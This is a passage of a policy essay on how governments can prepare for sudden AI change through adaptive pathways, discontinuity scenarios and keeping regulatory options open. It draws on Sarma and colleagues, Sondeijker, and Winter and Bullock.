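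An adaptive pathway combines several triggers into a longer plan. The government takes the steps that are useful in most futures, monitors stated measures, and switches to another sequence of policies before the current one stops working. The Californian water agency's adaptive plan checked supply and demand every five years. Even an annual check is too slow for AI. An official who checked the best ARC-AGI-3 score every March would have seen 0.5 per cent in 2026 and close to 100 per cent in 2027, unless ARC Prize had replaced the test by then.

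Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to follow several indicators in real time and to look for discontinuities as well as extending trends. One of their proposed triggers for revising long-term assumptions is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure measures something slightly different and covers only one company. It rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, and would pass 50 per cent in February 2027 if it kept rising by the same amount each month, or by October 2026 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. In either case, an annual review could miss the trigger.

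More frequent monitoring helps governments notice a change sooner, but it does not shorten the time they need to respond, such as the time to negotiate a treaty. By the time they are ready, the policy they planned to switch to may no longer be feasible. For example, a halt that depends on controlling a few large data centres will not work once people can run dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

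### Starting from the break

In her 2009 doctoral thesis, Saartje Sondeijker criticises scenario writers for staying too close to existing trends. She cites a comparison of scenarios from the 1990s, many of which assumed that current conditions would last for decades. Her own method starts from discontinuities. Participants identify what prevents structural change, describe a desirable future system, and then work out what would have to change and who could bring that about. Sondeijker cares more about creating urgency and changing how participants think than about plausibility.

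Normative scenarios correct the assumption that institutions will stay as they are, which failed in the summer of 2026. But they describe a break that participants want, such as a move to sustainable energy, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was unwelcome. To prepare for an unwelcome break, an analyst would have to change the exercise to begin the morning after one. For example, one company's AI now does most of its own research, and the president wants to know by evening what the government can do. Officials could quickly discover that they had no legal right to see the company's records.

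Speed is again a problem. The method deals with changes over 25 to 50 years, which look gradual over decades even if they are uneven from year to year. One of her case studies, on care and building, ran from February to July 2008. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent over a period of about the same length. Officials could hold a much shorter workshop, but they would have less time to question their assumptions, which is the main purpose of the method.

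Starting from a discontinuity also requires choosing which one. A ministry that rehearses a runaway research loop may be no better prepared for the collapse of a treaty. It would do better to rehearse several discontinuities and look for what it lacked in all of them, such as a secure line to the developers or someone with the authority to act on a weekend.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock draw a similar conclusion in *Radical Optionality*: governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the capacity to regulate well later. They argue from four premises: AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years; nobody knows what such systems will be able to do; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and building the capacity for this oversight takes years.

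Their proposals are mostly modest. Developers would report safety information to the government. An earlier US federal plan for this, since abandoned, would in effect have asked about five companies to send an email every few months. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when their company has done nothing illegal. A regulator would update the definition of a frontier model, which would avoid the problem with the Californian bill. The government would also recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies, fund its own testing institute properly, and help companies protect their models from theft.

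The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit. They think even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money is acceptable when so much is at stake. But a 5 per cent chance of some benefit justifies the cost only if the benefit is large enough, and the same money could go to a better measure. Experts are also scarcer than money, so a ministry that puts its best engineers on one project takes them away from another.

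Their argument that these measures help in many futures is stronger. A legislator who favours light regulation needs good information to know whether it is working, and one who favours a halt needs inspectors. Wright and Goodwin suggest judging strategies by their flexibility, diversity and insurability, and adding ideas from crisis management. A trained incident team is more flexible than a law that requires one particular test, because the team can respond to a cyberattack one month and a failed safety test the next.

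However, a break can come before an option is ready. Suppose the necessary capacity takes three years to build. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a break that requires it, the government has a 73 per cent chance of finishing in time. At 30 per cent a year, this falls to 34 per cent. Half-built capacity would still be of some use, and a larger budget might shorten the three years, but security checks, training and new laws all take time. Sarma and colleagues concede that events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend if some developers' short timelines are right.

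Waiting can also remove options. Once somebody has stolen or published a model, nobody can recall every copy. A country that would have accepted a treaty while it was behind may refuse after catching up. Winter and Bullock recognise the first danger and so emphasise security heavily, but they oppose, on its merits, a treaty prohibiting frontier AI, and they say less about keeping that option available. An analyst who ranks an international halt highly would have to add preparations for it to their list, especially a register of chips and practice in inspecting data centres.

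Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being enough, but they leave out a broad expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. This is a good reason, but the omission weakens their strategy most when events move fastest, because even well-informed officials can only ask a company to stop a training run if they lack the authority to stop it themselves.

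A narrower power might be an acceptable compromise. A legislature could let a named official halt a specific training run for 30 days. A court would review the halt within a week, and only the legislature could extend it. A malicious government could still abuse this power, though less easily than an open-ended one. The 30 days would be useful only if the government already had inspectors who could find out what had gone wrong and, if a rival state's developers were still training, a contact in that state's government.
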